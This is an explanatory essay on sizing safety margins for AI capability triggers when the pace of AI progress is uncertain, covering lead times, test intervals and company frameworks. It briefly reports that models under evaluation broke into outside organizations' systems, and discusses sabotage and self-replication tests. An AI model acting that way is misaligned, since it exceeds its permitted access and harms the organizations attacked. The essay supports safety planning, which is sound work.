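# Setting the safety margin for AI capability triggers when the speed of progress is uncertain

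## What a capability trigger is and why it sits below the unsafe level

A capability trigger is a measured level of ability in an AI model at which a preset response, such as stronger safeguards or a pause in training, must begin. The relevant abilities are those that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as advising a novice on making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks, or carrying out AI research without human researchers. Several developers of the most capable ("frontier") models publish policies based on such triggers. The trigger has to sit below the level that would be unsafe because tests are imperfect, decisions and safeguards take time, and models keep improving in the meantime. How far below depends on how fast AI will improve, which nobody can forecast with confidence.

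The first such policies appeared in late 2023. In 2024 sixteen companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later compared twelve published policies. It found that nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They add that new laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, increasingly require such frameworks, but they think companies have produced the thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification".

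Other dangerous industries set limits on risk itself. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts that figure with frontier AI, where the limits are usually capability levels. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk the ideal thing to limit but judge present estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Capability is a practical compromise because it is easier to assess than risk and more closely related to danger than compute is.

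### How the policy works

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the policymaker first names a dangerous ability. The ability is advising a malicious person, step by step, until that person has a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Somebody then tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the policy lets the developer release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

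A policy can also set several triggers at successively higher levels. OpenAI's 2023 framework had a "high" level, at which the company would strengthen safeguards or hold back release, and a "critical" level, at which it would stop developing the model further.

Even a well-placed trigger protects people only if the developer carries out the planned response, so it matters how firmly the developer has committed to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, still maps capability thresholds to safeguards. But the company now separates its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

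### The gap and the clock

The unsafe level is the capability level at which a model would pose unacceptable risk under the safeguards then in place. Better safeguards raise this level, so a model that was unsafe can later become acceptable without any change to the model itself. The safety margin is the gap between the capability trigger and the unsafe level, and it needs a named unit to be meaningful.

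Company documents rarely use these terms, and "threshold" can mean either the trigger or the unsafe level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic definition under which reaching a Capability Threshold means that risk has risen meaningfully if the old safeguards stay in place, which is close to the unsafe level. But in Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the tests also had thresholds, which Anthropic deliberately set slightly below the capabilities that worried it. Anyone judging a published margin should first check whether the published number describes the trigger or the unsafe level.

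The margin is there to cover the delay between a model passing the trigger and the safeguards working. In a hypothetical case, a developer tests its newest model every three months, and on January 1 the model scores below the trigger. Training continues, and the model passes the trigger on February 1, but nobody notices because the next test is not due until April 1. The tests take a month. Management takes another month to accept the result and order the safeguards, and engineers then need three months to build them and check that they work. The safeguards start working on September 1, seven months after the model passed the trigger.

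The lead time runs from when a model passes the trigger unnoticed to when the required safeguards work. In the example it is seven months, only three of which were spent building anything. If the model would not reach the unsafe level until October, the margin was large enough. If it gets there on July 1, the result is overshoot, which means reaching or passing the unsafe level before the safeguards work. The developer then holds a dangerous model for two months behind protections meant for a weaker one. Pausing training on May 1, when the test result arrived, might have prevented this, but it could not have undone the previous three months of growth.

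Developers set triggers in advance for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, makes this point about biological, chemical and advanced cyber risks, where safeguards may need significant resources and lead time. If a developer waits for a worrying result before discussing how to respond, the discussion adds to the lead time.

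### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model is approaching or has passed a level of ability that could enable severe harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its methods, lists several kinds. Some use multiple-choice questions, some have human experts grade the model's free answers, and some give the model practical tasks to work through with software tools. The most direct are human uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a difficult task with the model's help.

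The ideal test of a dangerous capability would ask novices to make and release a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, most of which are easier than the dangerous task. A model that fails an easy biology test would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but a model that passes can still be far from the dangerous ability. The Carnegie Endowment primer concludes that a policy can leave a buffer by starting the response when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. Part of the safety margin therefore comes from the nature of the tests and would exist even if safeguards took no time to put in place.

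Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, software tools, further training or more computing time per answer. A model's score reflects the tester's effort as well as the model's ability, so if the tester does too little, a model can score below the trigger when its ability is above it. Shah and colleagues use as their standard the amount of enhancement that a motivated bad actor would carry out, but they concede that there is no clear point at which a tester has done enough.

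Effective compute is one of two units often used to describe how far a model has come. It measures how much computation training the same model would have taken with older methods. If a developer uses three times as much computing power as before, and its methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold. In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a safety margin of a factor of six in effective compute. The unit is convenient for planning a training run, but it describes what went into a model, and two models with equal effective compute can differ in a particular dangerous skill.

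Time horizon is a more direct measure of what a model can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. Growth in either unit is easiest to count in doublings. A margin of two doublings on the time horizon would put the trigger at a quarter of the unsafe level.

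Neither unit is enough to establish how dangerous a model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world.

### Why takeoff speed matters

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow once AI contributes heavily to AI research. AI systems that can do research help build better AI systems, which are better still at research, and this feedback loop may accelerate progress. Shah and colleagues find such acceleration plausible, while noting that economists disagree widely about it. They warn that it could leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

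If the safety margin is *M* doublings and each doubling takes *D* months, the margin provides *M* × *D* months. The whole lead time must fit within those months, less any allowance for faulty tests. The developer chooses *M* but does not determine *D*, or at least not alone.

Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that estimates the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of human cognitive work and AI that could automate nearly all of it. His median estimate was three years, during which effective compute would grow by a factor of 10,000. That is a little over 13 doublings, or one every 2.7 months if the pace is even. A margin of two doublings of effective compute would then last about five and a half months, which is shorter than the seven-month lead time in the timeline above, so the developer would overshoot. If the same growth took ten years, each doubling would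 take nine months and the margin would last eighteen, long enough for the developer to avoid overshoot with the same tests and trigger.

Shah and colleagues report that developers set their buffers either in effective compute or in months. A buffer in months can mislead because setting one means assuming a rate of progress. If progress becomes twice as fast, a nominal six-month buffer shrinks to three months, even if the policy stays the same. Anthropic treats a doubling of pace as a trigger in its own right. One of its tests for automated AI research is whether AI progresses as much in one year as it would have in two at the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause.

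Nobody knows how fast AI capabilities will advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible courses to 2030. A safety margin chosen for a plateau would be far too small if progress accelerated dramatically.

### The two errors

If the margin is too small, a model may overshoot the unsafe level. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model turned out to have passed the next danger level during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and convene its chief executive, head of security and others to decide whether to delete them. Overshoot is worse if the model is already in use, because the developer can withdraw access but cannot recall advice that users have already received, or weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

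A margin that is too large leads developers to delay safe models or add burdensome safeguards to them. Monitoring for misuse can slow a model's answers and block harmless requests. Users wait longer for useful systems, and the public may never get the weights of a model that would have done no harm. Koessler and colleagues describe one common cause of this error. Companies ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm but neglect how likely that is, although criminals may lack access to the model or society may have built up its defenses. An over-cautious trigger can also become less effective over time. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would replace a test that proved overly conservative. That is sensible, but a developer that has explained away several false alarms will find it easier to explain away a real one.

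Competition complicates both errors. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, so caution by a single company could leave the world less safe. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weak or unverifiable trigger, its rivals feel pushed to match it. Both arguments favor common minimum triggers, but they don't determine how large the margin under those triggers should be.

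Moving the trigger down makes overshoot less likely and needless cost more likely, and moving it up does the reverse. Only better tests, faster decisions and safeguards prepared early can reduce both errors together. With those held fixed, someone has to choose, and the choice goes most easily in this order:

1. State the unsafe level, and choose a unit for the gap.
2. Count the lead time, including the wait between tests.
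3. Allow for the amount by which tests may understate a model's ability.
4. Forecast how far models will advance during the lead time if progress stays steady.
5. Add an allowance for sudden jumps and for accelerating progress.
6. Choose the size of the margin, weighing overshoot against needless cost.
7. If no affordable margin is large enough, shorten the lead time, test more often or stop sooner.
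8. Write down the justification, which matters all the more now that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, and revise it as evidence comes in.

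## Stating the unsafe level and choosing a unit for the gap

The unsafe level is a capability, but it is unsafe because of the risk it creates, meaning the probability of a harm combined with its size. Deriving the level therefore starts with the risk that somebody is willing to tolerate. Koessler and colleagues divide the work into three steps: define the maximum tolerable risk, build a risk model that traces the pathways from capabilities to harm, and find the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that maximum.

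### From a tolerable risk to a capability

A limit on risk might allow a model to raise the yearly probability of a certain harm by at most a set number of percentage points. Whoever sets the limit must decide, among other things, which scenarios and what period it covers. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios account for less of the total risk. The US aerospace industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. A twelve-month period fits the business calendar but could exclude a weapons project that takes several years.

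When a danger already exists without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that AI causes, measured in absolute terms rather than as a percentage. A 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths. They leave open whether the baseline for measuring the increase should include AI systems that competitors already offer or soon will. If it does, each company can justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others will too.

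Regulators in other industries have set acceptable probabilities of harm by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying each other's limits or, more rarely, weighing costs against benefits. Copying gives little guidance for AI, because the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. AI developers often don't state an acceptable probability. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for it. That definition alone isn't enough to set an unsafe level, because many capabilities have some chance of contributing to such harm.

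Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through the remaining steps for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti's model estimates how many people have the relevant education, what share of them could make the virus, how many the authorities would stop, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

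AI has this capability if it passes two tests. In a controlled trial, its help must enable an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. A panel of experts must also judge that it can help produce satisfactory attack plans. Righetti estimates that such AI, without further safeguards, would raise the number of people able to carry out the attack from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly probability of an epidemic from this source would rise from 0.15 percent to about 1.0 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

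The increase in probability is about 0.85 percentage points. A regulator who tolerates an increase of one point would set the unsafe level above this capability, while one who tolerates a tenth of a point would set it well below. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) also reviewed the model, and their median estimates imply an increase of half a point. If the limit is between 0.5 and 0.85 points, the capability is unsafe by Righetti's estimates but acceptable by the reviewers'. Righetti's 90 percent interval for the yearly probability runs from 0.15 to 13 percent.

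This disagreement would hardly matter if the regulator borrowed a limit from another industry, because Righetti's increase is 8,500 times even the most lenient limit in the range above, which is one in a million. However, the estimated risk without AI is already 1,500 times that limit, so it is hard to know what such a limit would mean here. Those limits cover things like tunnels and the transport of dangerous goods, which a regulator can close or reroute.

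### How far to trust the risk estimates

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to justify whatever risk it later finds. Using the same measure for biological and hacking risks also keeps a company from accidentally being strict about one and lax about the other. But risk estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that must stay under a limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. Having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack would partly address this, because no single assessor would control the result.

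Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its risk estimate contradicts, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability brings substantial benefits. That seems right given how wide the intervals are, but it lets a company discard an inconvenient estimate.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, describe a more systematic method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They rank the tasks in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, by difficulty. They then ask experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve a particular task but nothing harder, and to estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with this model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that links test results to probabilities.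 Once the curves for each step of an attack are combined, a policymaker can look for the point on the benchmark where total risk passes the limit. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts provided estimates for one kind, and language models simulating experts helped extend the work to the other eight. The human estimates of how much AI would help attackers varied more for harder benchmark tasks. This is a problem for setting an unsafe level, which will usually lie among the harder tasks. The paper recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions at present.

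In biology, a test score and a danger can be far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

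Taken literally, those answers mean that the risk had already grown fivefold. But most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a later randomized trial, in which people did laboratory work with and without AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, an outbreak would be only about twice as likely, which suggests that risk doesn't rise in proportion to the results of even a realistic test.

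David Duvenaud met the same problem while working with a team at Anthropic on tests for sabotage by AI models. In his talk *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (2024), he explained that a model's failure at a few frightening tasks is poor evidence that it is harmless, since it may be dangerous in some other way. Many tasks can also be trivial or impossible depending on the set-up. For example, misleading a novice who trusts the model is easy and misleading an expert may be very hard, but nobody knows which of them a model would have to mislead in a real attack. The team tried to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering, but could not defend the combinations.

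The team's later tests put the model in more realistic settings, with some of the oversight it would face in use. The researchers measured single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that would occur in a year of use, and worked backward to a threshold. To use invented numbers, if a model has 200,000 opportunities for sabotage in a year and the developer accepts a 1 percent chance that even one succeeds, the success rate has to stay below about one in 20 million per opportunity. No practical number of trials could measure a rate that low directly, so the threshold depends on assumptions about how the results of small tests scale up. Duvenaud still called the tests "toy" in an important sense and said they did not establish exactly where thresholds should go.

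Anyone who states an unsafe level should record whether it is a central estimate or a deliberately cautious one. Otherwise one group may set the level low to allow for uncertainty about the threat, and another may widen the safety margin for the same reason, which counts the same uncertainty twice.

### Different safeguards, different unsafe levels

Forecasts about epidemics give a sense of how far safeguards can raise the unsafe level. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. Their median estimate of yearly epidemic risk was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent with two protections in place. The first required developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private and defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The second was a law requiring companies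 that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. If the tolerable total were 0.5 percent a year, the same capability would be above the unsafe level without these protections and below it with them.

AI developers don't control the law that requires DNA sellers to check their orders. If an unsafe level assumes these checks, it should fall when a government repeals the law or sellers ignore it, even if the model and the developer's own safeguards stay the same. The Frontier Model Forum gives a related warning that capability thresholds alone can fail to account for how people will use a system after release.

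The unsafe level also depends on how the developer uses the model. In a guarded release, the developer keeps the weights, monitors requests and can block users or withdraw the model. With open weights, anybody can download the model, remove its refusals and train it further, so the unsafe level will usually be lower. Keeping a model inside the company prevents most outside misuse, but not theft, misuse by staff or harmful actions by the model itself. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing evaluation had broken into outside organizations' systems. A developer may therefore need one unsafe level for training and testing, another for guarded release and a third for open weights, each with its own trigger.

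### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, surveyed in autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) much more strongly than letting governments do so alone (−0.42), and they supported thresholds set by panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08).

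The experts also wanted thresholds to be justified (1.42) and to account for uncertainty (1.38), but did not settle on a method. Most favored basing capability thresholds on descriptions of how harm could occur, called threat models (1.05), but they thought many risks lacked an agreed threat model (1.06). They gave weaker support to deriving capability thresholds from risk limits (0.54). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk limit should automatically bar a release.

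Respondents disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by training compute. They were also divided on whether capability thresholds should decide when to pause development and whether open models need separate thresholds. Private-sector respondents leaned against separate thresholds for open models (an average of −0.42), while everyone else leaned in favor (0.52). Private-sector respondents, who are the most likely to operate a trigger, were also less convinced that capability thresholds should be derived from risk limits as described above (−0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else). Only 44 percent of the invited experts took part, and Schuett and colleagues concede that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

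In practice companies have mostly set the levels themselves. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to this, citing Google's 2025 report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that later versions might reach the "critical capability level" within months. Google sped up its work on safeguards, which is what an early warning is for. But Google alone had chosen the level, judged whether the model had reached it and decided on the response. Newman and colleagues would give governments, universities and civil society a part in all three, as food and drug regulation does.

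### Four units for the gap

A developer can measure the gap between the trigger and the unsafe level in effective compute, benchmark or index points, time horizon, or calendar time.

**Effective compute** is available earliest, since a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it misses improvements made after training, such as better software tools. The Frontier Model Forum notes that compute-based limits can also miss small models with harmful abilities and make testers evaluate many large, harmless ones.

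**Benchmark points** measure the danger most directly when the tasks resemble steps in the threat scenario, but a point has no fixed size. Going from 85 to 95 percent may take far more progress than going from 45 to 55, and near the top of the scale the scores no longer separate models. Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks that have reached this stage. An index that combines many benchmarks has a longer range, but averaging can hide changes in the one skill that matters. Converting points into another unit requires comparing models that have scores in both. For example, if models with an index score of 50 have time horizons of about 5 hours and models with a score of 60 have horizons of about 20 hours, ten points equal two doublings of the time horizon in that part of the scale, though the next ten may equal more or fewer.

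**Time horizon** is easy for a manager to picture and has no maximum score, although testers do run out of long tasks. METR estimated a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and cited it in concluding that the model was a low-risk step for both the automation of AI research and models copying themselves beyond human control. The unit suits dangers that involve long independent work better than it suits biological advice, where a model could give a novice the crucial answer in a minute. It is also imprecise. METR's range for that model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is more than two doublings.

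**Calendar time** is the unit in which people build safeguards, so any margin has to become months eventually, at an assumed rate of progress.

Converting between the other units also depends on rates of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that over the past year effective compute grew eightfold (three doublings) and the time horizon grew fourfold (two doublings). Each doubling of the time horizon then corresponds to 1.5 doublings of effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 margin, a factor of six in effective compute, is about 2.6 doublings. Dividing by 1.5 gives about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, or a factor of about 3.3. At one doubling every six months, the margin equals a little over ten months of progress.

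Converting between training compute and the time horizon works only while the ratio between their growth rates stays the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers some support for a steady ratio. Training compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper shows that if spending on compute also drives the discovery of better methods, growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. But its model does not allow for a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more computing power, so the conversion is least reliable in a fast takeoff, when a developer would need it most.

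Converting the margin to calendar time can also give too few months if progress is slower than assumed. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, Whitfill and colleagues find that AI systems could reach a one-month time horizon, at 80 percent reliability, seven years later than the simple trend suggests. It makes sense to set the margin in a unit of capability first, then convert it to months and state the assumed rate of progress. A new forecast then changes the number of months, but the margin the developer originally chose stays clear.

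### The running example

From here on, the example is a fictional developer worried about models that can carry out long technical projects alone. Under its present safeguards, it sets the unsafe level at a 50 percent time horizon of 160 hours, about four working weeks for a skilled person. This figure is invented. A real developer would derive its own as described above, and might need a different one for each use of the model. The example measures the margin in doublings of the time horizon, so each doubling added to the margin halves the trigger.

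| Unsafe level | Trigger with a margin of one doubling | Two doublings | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 320 hours | 160 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |

The trigger changes in proportion to the unsafe level. An error in the assumed unsafe level is dangerous if the developer discovers it late. Suppose the developer assumes 160 hours, chooses a margin of two doublings and sets the trigger at 40 hours. If the true unsafe level is 80 hours, only one doubling of margin remains. At six months per doubling, the developer has six months to respond instead of the twelve it planned for. If the true level is 40 hours, the trigger is at the unsafe level and there is no margin. If the true level is 320 hours, the developer starts its response about six months earlier than it needed to.

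## How much time the margin must buy

Two sums show how large the safety margin has to be:

- Lead time = wait until the next check + time to run the tests + time to decide + time to put safeguards in place
- Margin = growth over the lead time + allowance for test error + allowance for jumps

The second sum works only on a logarithmic scale, such as a count of doublings. Suppose a model's time horizon grows fourfold during the lead time, and the tests may understate it by a factor of two. These factors multiply, so the unsafe level has to be eight times the trigger. In doublings, that margin is two for growth plus one for test error, or three. The growth term is the lead time divided by the doubling time.

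The wait for the next check depends on when a model happens to pass the trigger, which could be the day before a check or the day after one. The average wait is half the interval between checks, but planning for the average would allow too little time in about half of cases, so a cautious developer would allow for the whole interval.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) published the best-known version of this calculation. It promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools. Anthropic set its buffer at sixfold, larger than the fourfold test interval, so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

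In the worst case under the compute rule, a model passes the trigger just after a check. By the next check its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves only a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 of the sixfold margin. How long that lasts depends on the pace of progress. The table uses illustrative figures from Anthropic's current policy, which are growth of 9 times a year and, for progress twice as fast, 81 times a year.

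| Growth in effective compute | Whole sixfold buffer | Fourfold growth between checks | Remaining 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a year | 298 days | 230 days | 67 days |
| 81 times a year | 149 days | 115 days | 34 days |

If growth is smooth, the three-month rule triggers a check before the fourfold rule does at either of these rates. At 9 times a year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, leaving a factor of 3.5, or around 206 days. At 81 times a year, it triples between checks, and the remaining factor of two lasts 58 days. The fourfold rule would trigger a check first only if growth exceeded 256 times a year.

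Growth is not smooth, though, because a company trains large models one at a time, and a single run can cover a factor of 1.5 much faster than the yearly average suggests. In an invented example, a run uses computing power at a constant rate for 90 days and ends with nine times the effective compute of the previous model, which had just passed the trigger unnoticed. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 10, reaches four times that level on day 40, and reaches six times 20 days later. If the company starts a month of tests on day 40 and keeps training, the model passes the sixfold level ten days before the results arrive. The company could complete this run and still increase effective compute only ninefold over the year.

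A sixfold buffer seemed sufficient because of the rest of the policy. If a test tripped and the safeguards for storing the model weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training until they were. The buffer therefore had to cover only the wait before the tests and the tests themselves, since the pause would leave time to make a decision and build the safeguards. A developer that doesn't intend to pause needs a much larger buffer. If the tests, decision and safeguards take six months in total, effective compute growing 9 times a year triples in that time. Combined with the fourfold growth before the check, that requires a 12-fold buffer. At 81 times a year, it requires a 36-fold buffer. Neither figure allows for test error or jumps.

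Testing more often leaves much more time. Anthropic suggested that higher danger levels might call for a check at every doubling of effective compute. With the same sixfold buffer, a factor of three would then remain in the worst case. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that lasts 183 days instead of 67.

### The margin inside the scoring rule

Part of Anthropic's buffer came from how it scored the tests. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for the ability to operate and spread without human help, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and release it on a test network of almost undefended computers. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it tripped the trigger if it passed at least half the tasks.

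Counting one success in ten tries as a pass is a far stricter safety standard than requiring reliable success. If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of them will pass a task about half the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.93 to the tenth power, or 48 percent. Anthropic counted one success in ten because it thought further work could probably raise such a model's success rate much higher with little trouble. It described the 50 percent mark as a conservative choice to implement the buffer.

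However, this rule does not show that the buffer is a factor of six. To establish that, a developer would have to know how much more effective compute turns a model that succeeds occasionally into a dangerous one. In a review of its policy's first year, included in the policy's public history, Anthropic (2026) found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques did not allow confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on past observations and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

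In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. That is a fair description of the evidence, but it also means that Anthropic could not show it had met the only numerical buffer target in its policy.

### Test intervals then and now

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's entire buffer is also a sixfold increase, so a company that combined that buffer with Google DeepMind's interval could reach the unsafe level by the time it tested.

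| Company | First framework | Longest wait under the compute rule, at 9 times a year | Later framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 4 times, and every 3 months (2023) | 230 days | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months; no compute interval (July 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every 6 times, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | 298 days | Regular tests, with alerts meant to warn before the next round; no number (2025) |
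| OpenAI | Every 2 times (2023) | 115 days | Tests for new or updated systems that could plausibly reach a threshold; no number (2025) |

Anthropic abandoned its interval in two steps. In 2024 it kept the fourfold rule but extended the interval from three months to six, because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Its latest round had finished three days late, and the company said the extra days had improved the results. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy explains that the second rule was based on calendar time because the company could not measure how much fine-tuning and similar improvements added to capabilities. A calendar rule is a sensible fallback, but it allows more growth between checks when those improvements speed up.

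Anthropic's 2026 rewrite replaced both rules with a schedule for publishing risk reports. The reports appear every three to six months and describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report appears, an outsider may therefore be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic also promises separate analyses in some cases, for example within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already analyzed publicly. Of the three companies, only Anthropic still has a number in its later framework, and that number governs reporting. None of the three states the size of its margin.

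OpenAI may soon replace the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The technology news site The Decoder noted that the 2025 version relies on scalable tests, which can make frequent checks easier.

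The replacement was slow to appear. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company was still working on a framework to codify this. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts between October 7 and November 9, none of them a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protections for the research, internal use and release stages.

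At the end of November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits under which developers would show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each agreed capability threshold, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer that timed its checks by perplexity would need a second rule to cover those gains, much as Anthropic needed its calendar rule in 2023.

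Tying checks to events, such as the start of a training run or a release, places tests at the point of decision and can mean more checks when a company is releasing models quickly. But it doesn't limit how far a model can improve between two events. Someone judging such a framework has to ask the company for its actual test dates and use the longest gap between them as the wait.

### How long testing and deciding take

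OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 gives an unusually well-dated example. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, the highest level in its framework. This provisional conclusion was based on expert opinion and internal tests from "the past few days". On September 1, 25 days later and after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the critical threshold.

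Which of those dates belongs in the lead time depends on what the developer does between them. OpenAI paused some work on Astra at the provisional stage, so its response began well before the final decision. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy had a written rule that the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. A developer with such a rule and a record of following it can justifiably count a few days for the decision, while one that waits for certainty should count a month or more.

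Outside review can add to the time the margin must cover. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its risk reports to comment within 30 days. The company does not currently have to wait for their comments before its board reviews the report, though it says it may require this later. If it does, the margin should include those 30 days.

### How long safeguards take

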